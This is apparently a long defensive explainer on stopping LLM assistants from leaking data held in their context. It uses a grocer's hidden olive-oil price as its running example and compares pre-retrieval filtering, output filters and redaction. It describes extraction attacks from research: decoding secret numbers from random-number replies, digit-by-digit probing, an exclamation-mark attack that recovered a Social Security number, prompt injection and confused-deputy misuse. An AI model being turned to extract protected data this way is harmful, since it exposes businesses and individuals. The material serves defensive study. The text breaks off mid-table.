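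The researchers then sent ordinary requests, such as one for a list of random numbers of a given length. They trained small language models, which they call decoders, to work out the secret from the replies. These were the best results:

| Digits in the secret | Recovered | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of secrets on six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 | 100% of secrets on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
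| 4 | 82% of secrets on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

The 82% came from an attack that finds the secret one digit at a time by asking for random numbers that start with the digits found so far. Suppose the secret is 4729. A list of 100 random four-digit numbers would include it only about 1% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence that the model is avoiding it. But a list of 100 random four-digit numbers starting with 472 should include it about ten times, and would omit it by chance only about 0.003% of the time. With fixed requests, the researchers recovered only 44% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step-by-step attack did worse than fixed requests, recovering 23% of secrets compared with 44%.

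On two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the attack did no better than chance for secrets of four or more digits. Grok 4.1 Fast must still have leaked something, because in a separate measurement of eight-digit secrets, the researchers guessed the first digit correctly more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

All these figures are best cases, because the researchers reported the request and number of replies that revealed the most for each model and length. Requests for lists of numbers leaked by far the most, while open-ended writing and longer conversations leaked almost nothing in this test. Every two-digit test number had also appeared in the decoders' training data, but most of the longer ones had not.

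### Why firmer instructions can make it worse

Fairoze and colleagues think that a model told to protect a number writes it less often than chance would predict, and that the decoder detects the gap. They call this suppression and measure it for a secret of *N* digits as:

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

*P*(secret) is the share of the model's *N*-digit numbers that match the secret. Suppression is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance predicts and 1 if it never appears. For two-digit secrets, Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63, so it wrote the protected number about 0.37% of the time instead of the 1% expected by chance.

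Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secrets more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that hardly do. Among the models that leak, GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

The researchers recovered the first digit of eight-digit secrets from Gemini 3.1 Pro every time. The model can't have been avoiding only the secret number, because leaving out one eight-digit number would hardly change how often the others start with the same digit. The secret must affect the model's choices more broadly.

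The researchers next changed the wording of the instruction. They trained their decoders on replies to the default instruction and used them, without further training, on replies to four others. The table shows how often they guessed each digit of a two-digit secret correctly, where chance is 10%:

| Model | Long formal policy | Default instruction | One short line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.25% | 43.30% | 5.40% |
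| GPT-5.4 | 61.75% | 42.00% | 16.95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.25% | 70.30% | 69.45% |

The long policy forbade the model to output, paraphrase or encode the secret, or to confirm guesses about it. This made the secret easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

The low figures for the short instruction may overstate its safety, because a decoder trained on replies to that instruction might have done better. This objection doesn't apply to the long policy, which leaked more even though the decoder hadn't been trained on replies to it either. But each figure is based on only ten secrets.

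Training may have a similar effect to firm wording. In OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits in the base version to 1.37 bits in the final one. With no leak, it would have been 6.64 bits. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that more capable models leak more because they follow instructions better. Their comparison of eight models across companies gives this only weak support, because the relationship is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is removed.

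### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must know how many digits the secret has and which model the target uses, though decoders trained on one model worked partly on some others. The secret must also come from a limited set of values. For four-digit secrets, the step-by-step attack used 200,000 practice queries, which cost about $5,000 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $11,400 on Gemini 3.1 Pro at August 2026 prices.

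That is a lot to spend on learning one grocer's oil price, but the attacker pays only once per model and can then use the decoder on every business that uses that model. The practice queries go to the public model, so the grocer would see only a few customer requests for random numbers.

The attack also requires the developer to have told the model which value to protect. When Fairoze and colleagues put other numbers of the same length in the context window, the decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance on most models, but no more often than chance on the rest. The grocer's fruit rule gives the model no particular number to avoid. If he added "Never reveal that we pay £4,729 for oil", he would create the conditions for this attack.

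The other numbers also seem to make recovery much harder. With them in the context window, the decoder recovered between 0.3% and 2.3% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is at least 30 times the rate expected by chance but far below 82%, although differences in method may explain part of the drop. The grocer's context window contains several prices, so it resembles this test more than the original one.

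### Memories, length and style

Secrets that aren't numbers can also affect an answer. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 15 randomly selected facts about a fictional user and had it do routine writing tasks. They trained a small model to judge from the text whether a particular fact had been in the context window. For comparison, they had DeepSeek-R1 look for explicit mentions of the fact.

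A model's advantage is its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, so random guessing scores zero. The trained model scored 0.319 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.058. From one email about the user's productivity at work, both models detected that the user had taken four days off to attend court, which the email mentioned. Only the trained model detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email did not mention.

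The trained model was often wrong about individual facts. It detected 63.8% of the facts that were present, but also reported about 32% of those that weren't. At DeepSeek-R1's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the facts that were present, compared with 8.2% for DeepSeek-R1. The test covered only one user's profile.

In a related experiment, *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave a model a secret word, such as "umbrella" or "entropy", and had it write a story. In some versions, the model was also told either to hide the word actively or not to reveal it. The same model, without access to the word, then read the story and had up to 20 guesses. The experiment first used 15 words, then 15 randomly chosen nouns to check that the leakage was not specific to the original list.

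Fairoze and colleagues also tried to identify which features of an answer carry the information. They used 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot and hid a single digit in the system prompt. Before analysing the replies, they deleted every digit from them, so the model could not have given the secret away by writing it. They then tried to guess it from the replies' length, from 22 features of their style, or from embeddings, which represent their meaning. Chance is again 10%:

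| Model | From length | From style | From meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.3% | 32.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 32.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The researchers could guess the digit from the answer's length more often than chance on every model, including GPT-5.4 nano, which had resisted the earlier attack. When they shuffled the secrets and repeated the analysis, the results fell back to chance, so the method itself was not producing the effect. The test used 80 examples per model and one-digit secrets, which are the easiest to recover. It doesn't show that anyone could learn a longer secret, such as a four-digit price, from an answer's length.

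### A Social Security number in exclamation marks

In their last experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave a personal assistant a file containing a random nine-digit US Social Security number. The attacker first asked the assistant, in deliberately obscure language, to use as many exclamation marks as the number's first digit, then asked for the other eight digits in the same form in a follow-up message. A separate model had learned how to phrase the first request through reinforcement learning.

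Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested in 70 trials, with context windows holding up to 256,000 tokens. Neither model revealed the number when asked directly.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First digit recovered | 68 of 70 | 62 of 70 |
| All nine digits recovered | 52 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Number also written out in digits | 69 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

Claude usually wrote out the number while working out how many exclamation marks to use. An exact filter like the one Deep and colleagues tested would have caught the number if it checked all of the text and recognised the number's format. But the filter would have to block the whole reply, because deleting only the digits would leave the exclamation marks. Gemini never wrote the number in digits, so an exact filter would have blocked none of its 29 complete leaks.

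Fairoze and colleagues conclude that training, privacy instructions and output filters are all insufficient. Their results are convincing for filters that search for the secret itself, since most of the leaks they measured do not require the secret to appear in the text. However, they did not test any filter against the exclamation-mark attack, and an exact filter would probably have stopped most of that attack on Claude.

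The researchers argue that an effective defence has to make the model's answers follow roughly the same distribution whatever the protected value is, which is close to noninterference. For a short number, a developer could train the model to write the secret as often as any other number. The model would sometimes print the secret by chance, but an observer couldn't tell which number was real. The researchers don't know how to extend this to secrets in ordinary text, because nobody can list every value the text might have. They also didn't test some simpler measures, such as adding random variation to answers or making all replies the same length.

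Answering by record number removes most of these signals, because the customer sees only the model's choice of fruit and none of its style, punctuation or random numbers.

### Subtracting one count from another

Counts can leak information without any code. Many search pages display a line such as "Showing 5 of 12 results". The grocer's customer can subtract 5 from 12 and learn that seven records are hidden. If a search for "pallet" displays "Showing 0 of 1", the customer also learns that one of the hidden records mentions a pallet.

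Hiding small counts is not enough. In 1979, in *The Tracker*, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz studied databases that publish only statistics and refuse to give any for very small groups. Suppose the grocer's assistant gives the total of the listed prices for any group of between two and ten records. It refuses to give a total for records that mention a pallet, because there is only one. The customer can ask instead for the total of all records that are either fruit or mention a pallet:

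$$£4{,}744.20 - £15.20 = £4{,}729.00$$

The first figure covers six records and the second covers the five fruit records, so the assistant permits both.

This subtraction works because no fruit record mentions a pallet. If the customer didn't know whether the two groups overlapped, he could use a more general formula. Let *q* be a count or a total, *C* the group he wants to know about, and *T* a group of moderate size, which the three researchers called a tracker:

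$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(T) - q(\text{not } T)$$

"The Tracker: A Threat to Statistical Database Security" showed that almost all databases contain a suitable tracker, a query that lets a user work out refused statistics from permitted ones, and that it is usually easy to find. A grocer whose page may show only fruit is safest calculating every count and total from the fruit records alone, so that the page says "Showing 5 of 5" and doesn't reveal how many other records exist.

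An agent can also leak a secret through the number of actions it takes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses this problem in CaMeL, a system that controls where an agent may send data. If an agent repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number, anyone who can read the website's access log can learn the number by counting the requests. None of the requests contains secret data, so none breaks a rule. For instance, if the grocer's agent checked a supplier's delivery page once for every pallet on order, the page's owner could work out how many pallets were on order.

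The paper recommends limiting the number of repetitions or combining them into a single request. For repetitions that depend on a secret, it also proposes a strict mode in which the agent needs the user's confirmation before it changes anything.

### Timing

Suppose the grocer filters results after the search, and a customer searches for records with prices above £4,500. The search finds record 11, the filter drops it, and the customer sees no results. The customer also sees no results for prices above £5,000, because the search finds nothing. But the first search may take slightly longer, because the filter has a record to check. The customer could narrow down the price in record 11 by changing the amount and timing each search.

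*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies attacks of this kind on databases. The attacker knows roughly what sort of data the database holds and the range of possible values, but not how the values are distributed. Some of the attacks use how long the database takes to process and filter a query, and others use the response itself. The paper describes measures that partly prevent these attacks, but still calls filtering after search "fundamentally flawed" when users can make complex queries, such as text searches. The results of such queries depend on the hidden data in more complicated ways than the result of an equality check does.

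A language model makes small delays harder to measure because its own response time varies. Suppose the filter adds one millisecond, and response times otherwise have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The customer would need about 7,200 replies to each search for the difference to reach three standard errors, which is enough to tell the two searches apart reliably. At 20 questions a day, that would take almost two years.

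Differences in length are easier to detect from timing. A reply that is 50 tokens longer because of something in record 11 could arrive noticeably later. The grocer can hide both kinds of delay by holding every reply, including refusals, for a fixed time. That time has to be long enough for the slowest reply, so even a customer who only wants the price of pears would have to wait that long.

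## Removing the other records before the model sees them

The leaks in the previous section all occurred because some part of the system, whether the model, an output filter or the search, used record 11, the purchase price of olive oil, while preparing a reply to a customer. Filtering the records before the search prevents this. The database searches only the five fruit records, so the price never enters the context window.

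### From the request to the query

When a request reaches the grocer's server, the application first works out who sent it. Staff log in, and their browsers then send a session token, a string that proves the login, with every request. Anyone without a valid token counts as a customer. The application looks up which labels that person may see and adds them to the database query as a condition. The database returns the closest records that meet the condition, and the application gives the model those records and nothing else. In pseudocode:

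```
function answer(request):
    user    = check_session(request.token)    # no valid token: "customer"
    labels  = permissions[user]               # customer: {"fruit"}
    records = search(database,
                     closest_to = request.question,
                     where      = record.label in labels,
                     limit      = 4)
    return model(request.question, records)
```

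The grocer maintains a table of permitted labels, and only the token determines which row applies. The question goes to the search and to the model, but it cannot change which labels are permitted. A customer who types that he is the grocer still gets the four closest fruit records.

Ordinary databases such as PostgreSQL can filter and rank records in one query. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) gives an example that selects records by organisation, date, category and list of permitted users, sorts them by distance from the question, and returns the closest five. A programmer could still leave the filter out of a new query, although Budigi and Sirigiri argue that nobody can forget it in this design. PostgreSQL's row-level security guards against that mistake by adding the filter automatically to queries from ordinary accounts.

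A label is enough for the grocer because anyone who may read one fruit record may read them all. In an office where each document has its own readers, the application can consult an authorization service, a program that tracks who may read what. With OpenFGA, one such service, developers can request a list of every document the user can view, then pass the documents' identifiers to the database as a condition on the search. OpenFGA's documentation recommends this method for users who have access to relatively few documents.

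### Who may choose the labels

A programmer might be tempted to let the model read the question and decide which labels to search:

```
labels = model("Which labels does this customer need?",
               request.question)              # unsafe
```

Most customers would get the right records. But a customer who persuaded the model to answer "purchasing" would get record 11, because the database would enforce the permission for that answer even though it was the wrong one.

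Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that he doesn't have himself. *AgentCap* (2026) describes the problem in agents, whose credentials often stay valid for a whole session. An injected instruction doesn't have to pass a permission check if it can redirect an agent that has already passed one. AgentCap ties each permission to an unforgeable object, and a fixed program outside the model checks every tool call. The grocer can apply the same principle by running each search with the permissions of the customer who asked, instead of giving the assistant an account that can read all twelve records.

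Models also make mistakes about permissions when nobody is attacking them. Liu and colleagues describe ARBITER, a system that uses AI to filter records according to the user's role. It was right on 85% of 389 queries, and its combined score for wrongly blocked and wrongly permitted requests was slightly worse than that of a simple fixed filter.

The model can safely narrow a search, as long as it cannot widen one. If the grocer is logged in and asks about staff, the model can suggest searching only the "staff" label. The application then searches only the suggested labels that the grocer has permission to search. If the model suggested "purchasing" for a customer, who lacks permission for that label, there would be no labels left to search.

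The customer's browser must not supply the labels either. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a filtered search in two arrangements, one where the user's own software ran the agent and called the search, and one where the server ran everything. The filter stopped every leak in both. However, a customer who can modify the software on his own computer can make it call an unfiltered search if the server offers one, so the server has to filter every search it accepts.

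### Why no question can reach the price

The argument that this design works takes only a few lines. As before, *x* is the question, *D* the database, *U* the users, and D with the subscript U the records that all of them may read. Let *g* stand for everything that happens after the filter, including the search and the model. Wutschitz and colleagues describe the whole system *f* as:

$$f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U)$$

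Now take a second database, *D′*, with the same permitted records and any hidden records whatever. Then:

$$f(x,D,U) = g(x,D_U) = g(x,D'_U) = f(x,D',U)$$

The two expressions in the middle are equal because *g* receives the same inputs in both. Each possible answer therefore has the same probability in both cases, as noninterference requires.

The question *x* can be any text, so the result covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions, because even a model that an attacker had built to reveal purchase prices could not reveal one it had never received. Wutschitz and colleagues allow the attacker to inspect the model's parameters and send it any question, and Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it receives.

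The same reasoning covers a long conversation. The probabilities of the first answer a customer gets don't depend on the purchase price, so he learns nothing about the price that would help him choose a better second question. The second answer is also independent of the price. A competitor who asks a thousand questions, adapting each to the earlier answers, therefore knows no more about record 11 than he did at the start.

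The assistant might still print £4,729 by chance, or by guessing from what it learned about oil prices in training. But it would print £4,729 just as often if the grocer paid £3,000, so the customer would have no reason to believe the number.

Arceo and Narsing tested a permission filter in OGX, an open-source framework. They created three fictional departments, finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each in a shared system. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of questions about another department's documents returned at least one of them. They also tried 90 prompt injections, which returned another department's documents 80% of the time when the user's software ran the agent and 62% of the time when the server did. With the filter, neither the questions nor the injections returned any of another department's documents.

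These figures measure what the search returned, not what the model told the user. The zero is more convincing than the one Deep and colleagues reported for their output filter, because a model cannot leak an encoded version of a document it never received. Ninety attacks would be far too few to show that a model reliably obeys an instruction, but the number matters less here because the proof already covers every wording, and the test is needed only to find mistakes in the software.

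### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the labels are correct. A purchase price filed under "fruit" will pass the filter. The server must also identify each user correctly, and only the grocer should be able to change labels or permissions. Arceo and Narsing make similar assumptions, including that nobody can change who owns a document once it is in the system. It is safest to hide unlabelled records from everyone except the grocer.

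The permitted records must also be the model's only source of information about the business. Wutschitz and colleagues assume that the model learned from public data. If the grocer trained a model on all twelve records, the purchase price could affect its parameters, and filtering the search would not remove that effect. The price could also reach the model through the system prompt, a second search tool that uses the grocer's own account, or an output filter that keeps the price on a deny-list. Mu and colleagues warn that permitted documents can still contain malicious instructions, but the pear supplier's instructions could obtain the purchase price only if the model had access to it in one of these ways.

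Finally, the assistant must not carry information from one user to another. Suppose the grocer asks what he pays for oil, and the software saves the answer for reuse. A customer who asks the same question then gets the saved answer without a new search. The software can prevent this by storing each answer with the asker's permitted labels and reusing it only for users with the same labels. It must also restrict access to conversation histories. If the grocer logs out on the shop's computer and a customer continues the conversation, the earlier messages may still contain the price.

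Hidden records can also affect keyword search results, though less obviously. Many search programs give rare words more weight, so they count how many records contain each word. If those counts include hidden records, adding a hidden record that mentions pears can change the order of the fruit results. The grocer can avoid this by counting only the permitted records.

### One index or several

Large databases usually search with an index, which finds close vectors quickly without comparing the question with every stored vector. Budigi and Sirigiri used a common type, HNSW, which links vectors to their neighbours and follows the links to find close matches. If all the grocer's records share one such index, the links depend on the hidden records too. The label condition keeps hidden records out of the results, but they can still affect which fruit records the search finds. This would be a very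 weak signal, but it means the proof does not strictly apply.

With only five fruit records, the grocer can skip the index and compare the question with each record. A larger business could build a separate index for each label, so that the fruit index contains only fruit records and the proof applies again. Separate indexes also protect against a query that omits the label condition, because a search of the fruit index cannot return a staff rota.

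Separate indexes are more work when users have overlapping permissions. The grocer is allowed to see all six labels, so his search has to cover six indexes, take the four closest records from each, and keep the closest four of those 24. That is manageable, but an office might need a different index for every group of people who share documents. Ten employees can form 1,023 groups, although in practice only some would have documents of their own.

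Arceo and Narsing share one model among all customer organisations and separate only the records it receives. They object to giving each organisation its own databases, models and tools because the cost would then grow with the number of organisations instead of with usage. Their argument depends on the model retaining nothing between requests.

### Ten results and no fruit

OpenFGA describes filtering after the search as the most common approach, and it can check many documents in a single request. If the check works, it keeps hidden records from the model, but it can leave the model with too few permitted ones.

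Suppose the grocer's business has grown to 1,000 records, of which 50 are fruit, and the search returns ten. If a record's label has no bearing on how closely it matches the question, the probability that none of the ten is fruit is:

$$\frac{\binom{950}{10}}{\binom{1000}{10}} \approx 0.60$$

About 60% of the time, the assistant would receive no usable records, even though the database contains 50. This would happen much less often with questions about fruit, because the search would favour fruit records. The problem mainly affects questions like "What's good value this week?", which match every kind of product.

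OpenFGA advises developers to fetch two or three times as many candidates as they need. In this example, fetching 20 records would reduce the chance of finding no fruit records to about 35%, and fetching 30 would reduce it to about 21%. To get ten fruit records on average, the search would have to return 200.

Arceo and Narsing measured the same effect using a database that could filter only after the search. They fetched five times as many results as they needed and calculated recall, the share of the relevant permitted documents that the search found. Recall was perfect with 100 chunks of text in the database, but fell to 0.1 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Real questions probably wouldn't produce this exact inverse proportion between recall and database size, but the downward trend agrees with the calculation above. They recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search,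 a feature called predicate pushdown.

They also describe the drawback of filtering after search as a loss of recall, not of security. That is correct by their measure, which counts hidden documents that get through. The 86.1% exposure rate that Liu and colleagues cite for fetching first and checking afterwards probably counts documents that the search had fetched before the check, since a working check would have removed them. But filtering after search does not satisfy noninterference. Writing top*ₖ* for the *k* records closest to the question, the two methods give the model:

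$$\text{before: } \mathrm{top}_k(x, D_U) \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \mathrm{top}_k(x, D) \cap D_U$$

Only the second expression contains the full database *D*. In the salad example, only the oranges passed the filter. If the grocer deleted record 11, the next closest record would take its place. If that record were the pears, the assistant could recommend two fruits instead of one, and a customer who noticed would learn something about a record he isn't allowed to see.

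A customer could use this to test guesses at the purchase price. Suppose the shop's page has a keyword search that shows up to five results, and he searches for all five fruit names together with a four-digit number. If the number appears in no record, the page shows all five fruits. If it is the purchase price, record 11 also matches and may take one fruit's place in the results before the filter removes that record. The page then shows only four fruits, so he can infer that his guess was probably right.

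The application can close this gap by fetching more records until it has enough permitted ones. If the search is exact, the customer then gets the same results as if the records had been filtered before the search, but the time taken still depends on the hidden records.

### Removing sensitive text instead of whole records

Some records mix permitted and hidden information. A supplier's letter might describe this week's pears and also mention what the grocer pays for them. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) proposes removing the sensitive parts after the search but before the answering model reads the text. The system stores rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients", and finds the ones that apply to the retrieved text. A language model then redacts the text without seeing the user's question, so an attack in the question cannot influence the redaction. The answering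 model receives the question and the redacted text in a separate prompt.

They based the design on a principle that also applies to the grocer. If an untrusted person will see a model's output, the model's input should not contain both unfiltered database text and that person's unfiltered words.

Their experiment directly compares putting a rule in the prompt with removing the text first. They tried two kinds of redaction, one that rephrases the text and one that extracts the sensitive words and replaces them with placeholders. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeyed. The completeness score measures how closely the answer matched the facts in an ideal answer that contained nothing sensitive. Both run from 0 to 1:

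| Method | Privacy, ordinary questions | Privacy, under injection | Completeness, ordinary questions | Completeness, under injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Text rephrased first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Sensitive words extracted first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

With the rules in the prompt, the model broke half of them even without an attack, and four-fifths under injection. Extracting the sensitive words first made the injection much less effective, because the attacker obtained text that was already redacted. However, completeness on ordinary questions dropped from 0.69 to 0.60, because the redaction also removed some harmless information. Under injection, completeness was about the same for every method, which Al Masoud and colleagues attribute to the model repeating the text it had received instead of answering the question.

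The comparison was small, with 20 synthetic articles, two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and one handwritten attack template. Larger models would probably follow the rules in the prompt more often, and stronger attacks would probably do more damage. The scoring program looked for specific words, such as a doctor's name, so it could miss a secret stated in other words.

Even the best method broke about one relevant rule in six when nobody was attacking it. The noninterference proof does not apply, because a model does the redacting and can miss things. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that the stored documents contain no hostile instructions, because one could switch off the redaction. The grocer could not assume that about a description his pear supplier wrote.

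Redacting after the search also leaves the search unprotected. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of a police database that must hide the names of people who committed minor offences. Somebody asks what offence John Doe committed, and the system replies that a man did not pay for parking. The user can infer that the man is John Doe, because the search used his name to find the record. Similarly, a customer could ask the grocer's assistant which product costs £4,729 a pallet. If the search found record 11 and the assistant answered "olive oil", that answer would confirm the price without stating it.

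A label filter can be combined with a redaction step. The filter would remove record 11 entirely, and the redaction step would remove sensitive phrases from records that customers are otherwise allowed to see. The grocer would then rely on a model's judgement only for these mixed records.

### Cost, stale permissions and lost answers

Xu and colleagues note that access and privacy controls commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the filtered search took about 19 milliseconds longer, about 14 of which were spent contacting the server that verified the user. A model took three to seven seconds to answer, so few users would notice the delay. But running the whole agent on the server added about three seconds per answer and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at busy times.

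Filtering during a search can be faster than filtering afterwards. When Budigi and Sirigiri searched 50,000 documents, a single query that included organisation and category conditions took 0.46 milliseconds, while searching first and then looking up the conditions in a separate table took 1.77 milliseconds. They simulated the two-part design inside PostgreSQL instead of using a specialised vector database, and they acknowledge that specialised systems are better for pure similarity searches at 100 million vectors.

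Permissions also change, and if the grocer moves a record from "fruit" to "purchasing", every copy of the label has to change too. Budigi and Sirigiri found that their two-part design was out of date for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each change. Storing the text, vector and permissions together let all of them change at once. The researchers also found hidden documents in the results of 0.2% of 1,000 queries with the two-part design and none with the single query. They simulated the programming errors that caused these leaks, so the 0.2% doesn't measure how common such errors are in practice.

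The delay can be much longer when the permissions come from another company's system. OpenFGA's documentation covers documents stored in services such as Google Drive, where a separate process has to copy the permissions across. An employee who loses access to a document in Google Drive can keep reading it through the assistant until that process next runs.

Maheshwar's tutorial *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC* uses SpiceDB, an authorization service from his employer, to show what happens when a user loses access to a document. A user called Kim can read a document that gives the number of paid holidays, and the assistant tells her there are 50. The program then removes her permission, requests a new list of the documents she can read, and asks the assistant the same question, which it can no longer answer. The program keeps the list in a variable, so if it had reused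 the old one, Kim would have received the same answer as before. An application should therefore look up permissions for every question and recheck any records that remain in the conversation from earlier questions.

The most serious objection is that the assistant can no longer give some useful answers. A customer who asks the price of milk gets no answer, even though the grocer displays it in the shop. The grocer can fix this by adding "dairy" to the customers' permitted labels, which is safer than giving the model every record and hoping it identifies the harmless ones.

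Wutschitz and colleagues offer some evidence that permitted records can be enough. They gave GPT-3 the first tenth of a scientific abstract and measured how well it predicted the rest, using perplexity, a score that is lower when the predictions are better. On 1,926 abstracts from Elsevier, a publisher, GPT-3 alone scored 10.9. Training it on all the articles in the collection improved the score only to 10.6, but letting it search other articles that all of the abstract's authors could read improved it to 9.71. Articles by a random author made the score slightly worse. GPT-3 is now an old model, and predicting an abstract differs from answering a customer. The experiment also didn't include a search of everybody's articles, so it didn't measure how much the restriction itself affected the score.

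Some questions need hidden information, such as whether olive oil is good value today. The grocer can decide what to tell customers and write a new record, such as "Olive oil, 10% off this week", labelled so that customers can read it. Wutschitz and colleagues use the term "declassification" for a deliberate decision to let more people see something. The decision has to remain deliberate, because if software changed the discount automatically whenever the purchase price changed, the public record would reveal something about that price, and the filter would let it through because customers have permission to read it.

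## What a filter on records does not protect

Filtering records before the search keeps record 11, the purchase price of olive oil, from customers as long as every label is right and the permitted records are the model's only source of information about the business. In practice, people in a shop choose the wrong label, type prices into the wrong field and save copies of old answers. The filter also doesn't control what happens to data the person asking is allowed to read.

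### Two meanings of "fruit"

The grocer labelled tomatoes as vegetables because cooks use them that way. Suppose he hires a manager who studied botany, and she changes the label to "fruit". Customers can now ask the assistant about tomatoes, which does no harm because their price is on display in the shop. But olives are also fruit to a botanist, and if she files everything made from them under "fruit", any customer can find out from the assistant what the grocer pays for olive oil.

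She would be right about olives, but the label also decides who may read the record. The grocer can store the subject and the permission in separate fields and have the filter use only the permission. That permission should hide a new record from customers until somebody approves it. The grocer then has to make an extra decision for every record, and customers can't see records about new fruit until he does.

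A wrong label is worse than an occasional lapse by a model, because the filter releases the same record every time a question matches it. In a shop with 950 hidden records, a 1% labelling error would make nine or ten of them public, and customers could read them without using any trick. However, the grocer can print and check a list of every record customers may read, while he could never check every answer a model might give.

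Large companies have the same problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot. They can exclude files from Copilot by sensitivity label, using data loss prevention (DLP) policies in Purview, Microsoft's data protection software. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" when no Copilot rule checks for that label. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* adds that a label-based policy cannot catch sensitive data that nobody has labelled. It also cites a Gartner survey in which 40% of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of data oversharing.

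According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to add a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. Automatic classification should find records that people forgot to label, but it can also miss some sensitive records and hide harmless ones.

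### A price in the notes

A record can have the right label and still contain text that belongs under another one. Suppose a member of staff adds a note to record 5, the pears: "Same supplier as the olive oil, now £4,729 a pallet." The record is still about pears, which customers may read about, but the filter passes whole records, so the model receives the purchase price too.

The grocer can divide each record into fields, with the name, shelf price and description for customers and the notes for staff. The database query then fetches only the customers' fields. This is as reliable as the label filter, but he has to rearrange his existing records, and staff have to type each fact into the right field. He can't divide a supplier's letter into fields as easily, and a model that redacts it can miss details it should remove.

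A program could also take 4729 from record 11 and search the fruit records for it whenever somebody saves a change. It would miss "nearly five thousand pounds", as an exact output filter would, and it would raise some false alarms. But customers couldn't use it to test guesses at the price, because it runs only when staff save a record.

### Labels that change in one place only

Suppose the grocer corrects record 11's "fruit" label in his stock system at nine in the morning. If the search index copies the labels only at midnight, the filter will use the old label for another 15 hours. For changes made at random times, the average delay is 12 hours with a nightly copy. An hourly copy reduces that to 30 minutes but runs 24 times as often.

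New rules can also start slowly. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, tested new Microsoft policies, including one that stops Copilot from using external email, and found that they took a long time to take effect. An administrator who doesn't test a policy might assume it protects the company as soon as he saves it.

The grocer's application can look up each search result in the stock system and drop any record that the customer may no longer read. This adds a lookup for every result, and the assistant stops working whenever the stock system does. Until the index is updated, a dropped record also leaves a gap in the results, which is the small leak that comes with filtering after search. A simpler precaution is to make changes in a safe order. To hide a record, the grocer should remove it from the index before he changes its label.

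### Letting a model apply the policy

If people label records badly, a developer might prefer to describe in plain language who may know what and let a model decide. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for companies that find labels costly to keep up to date. A language model reads a description of the user's role and judges whether the question suits that role. Another component checks the answer against the retrieved text, and the model then judges whether the user may see the answer.

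The test used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each kind of character may use only certain spells. A wizard may ask about Fireball, for example, but not about Cure Wounds. The correct decision was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128. The best version of the system, which used Qwen2.5-14B, made the right decision 85% of the time.

The grocer needs to know how the other 15% divides into leaks and wrongful refusals. Lorenzo and colleagues report a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.87. If these describe the decision to block, ARBITER blocked 91% of the questions it should have blocked, and 87% of its blocks were correct. The number of errors of each kind is then:

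$$\text{leaks} \approx 0.09 \times 261 \approx 23.5 \qquad \text{refusals} \approx 0.91 \times 261 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.87} - 1\right) \approx 35.5$$

Together these make 59 errors in 389 decisions, or 15%, which matches the reported accuracy. If the two figures described the decision to allow, the error rate would be only about 7%. The same calculation works for the fixed filter that ARBITER competed against, which compared the user's role with the labels on each spell:

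| System | Forbidden questions it answered | Permitted questions it refused | Leaks per 1,000 questions | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 9% | 28% | 60 | 91 |
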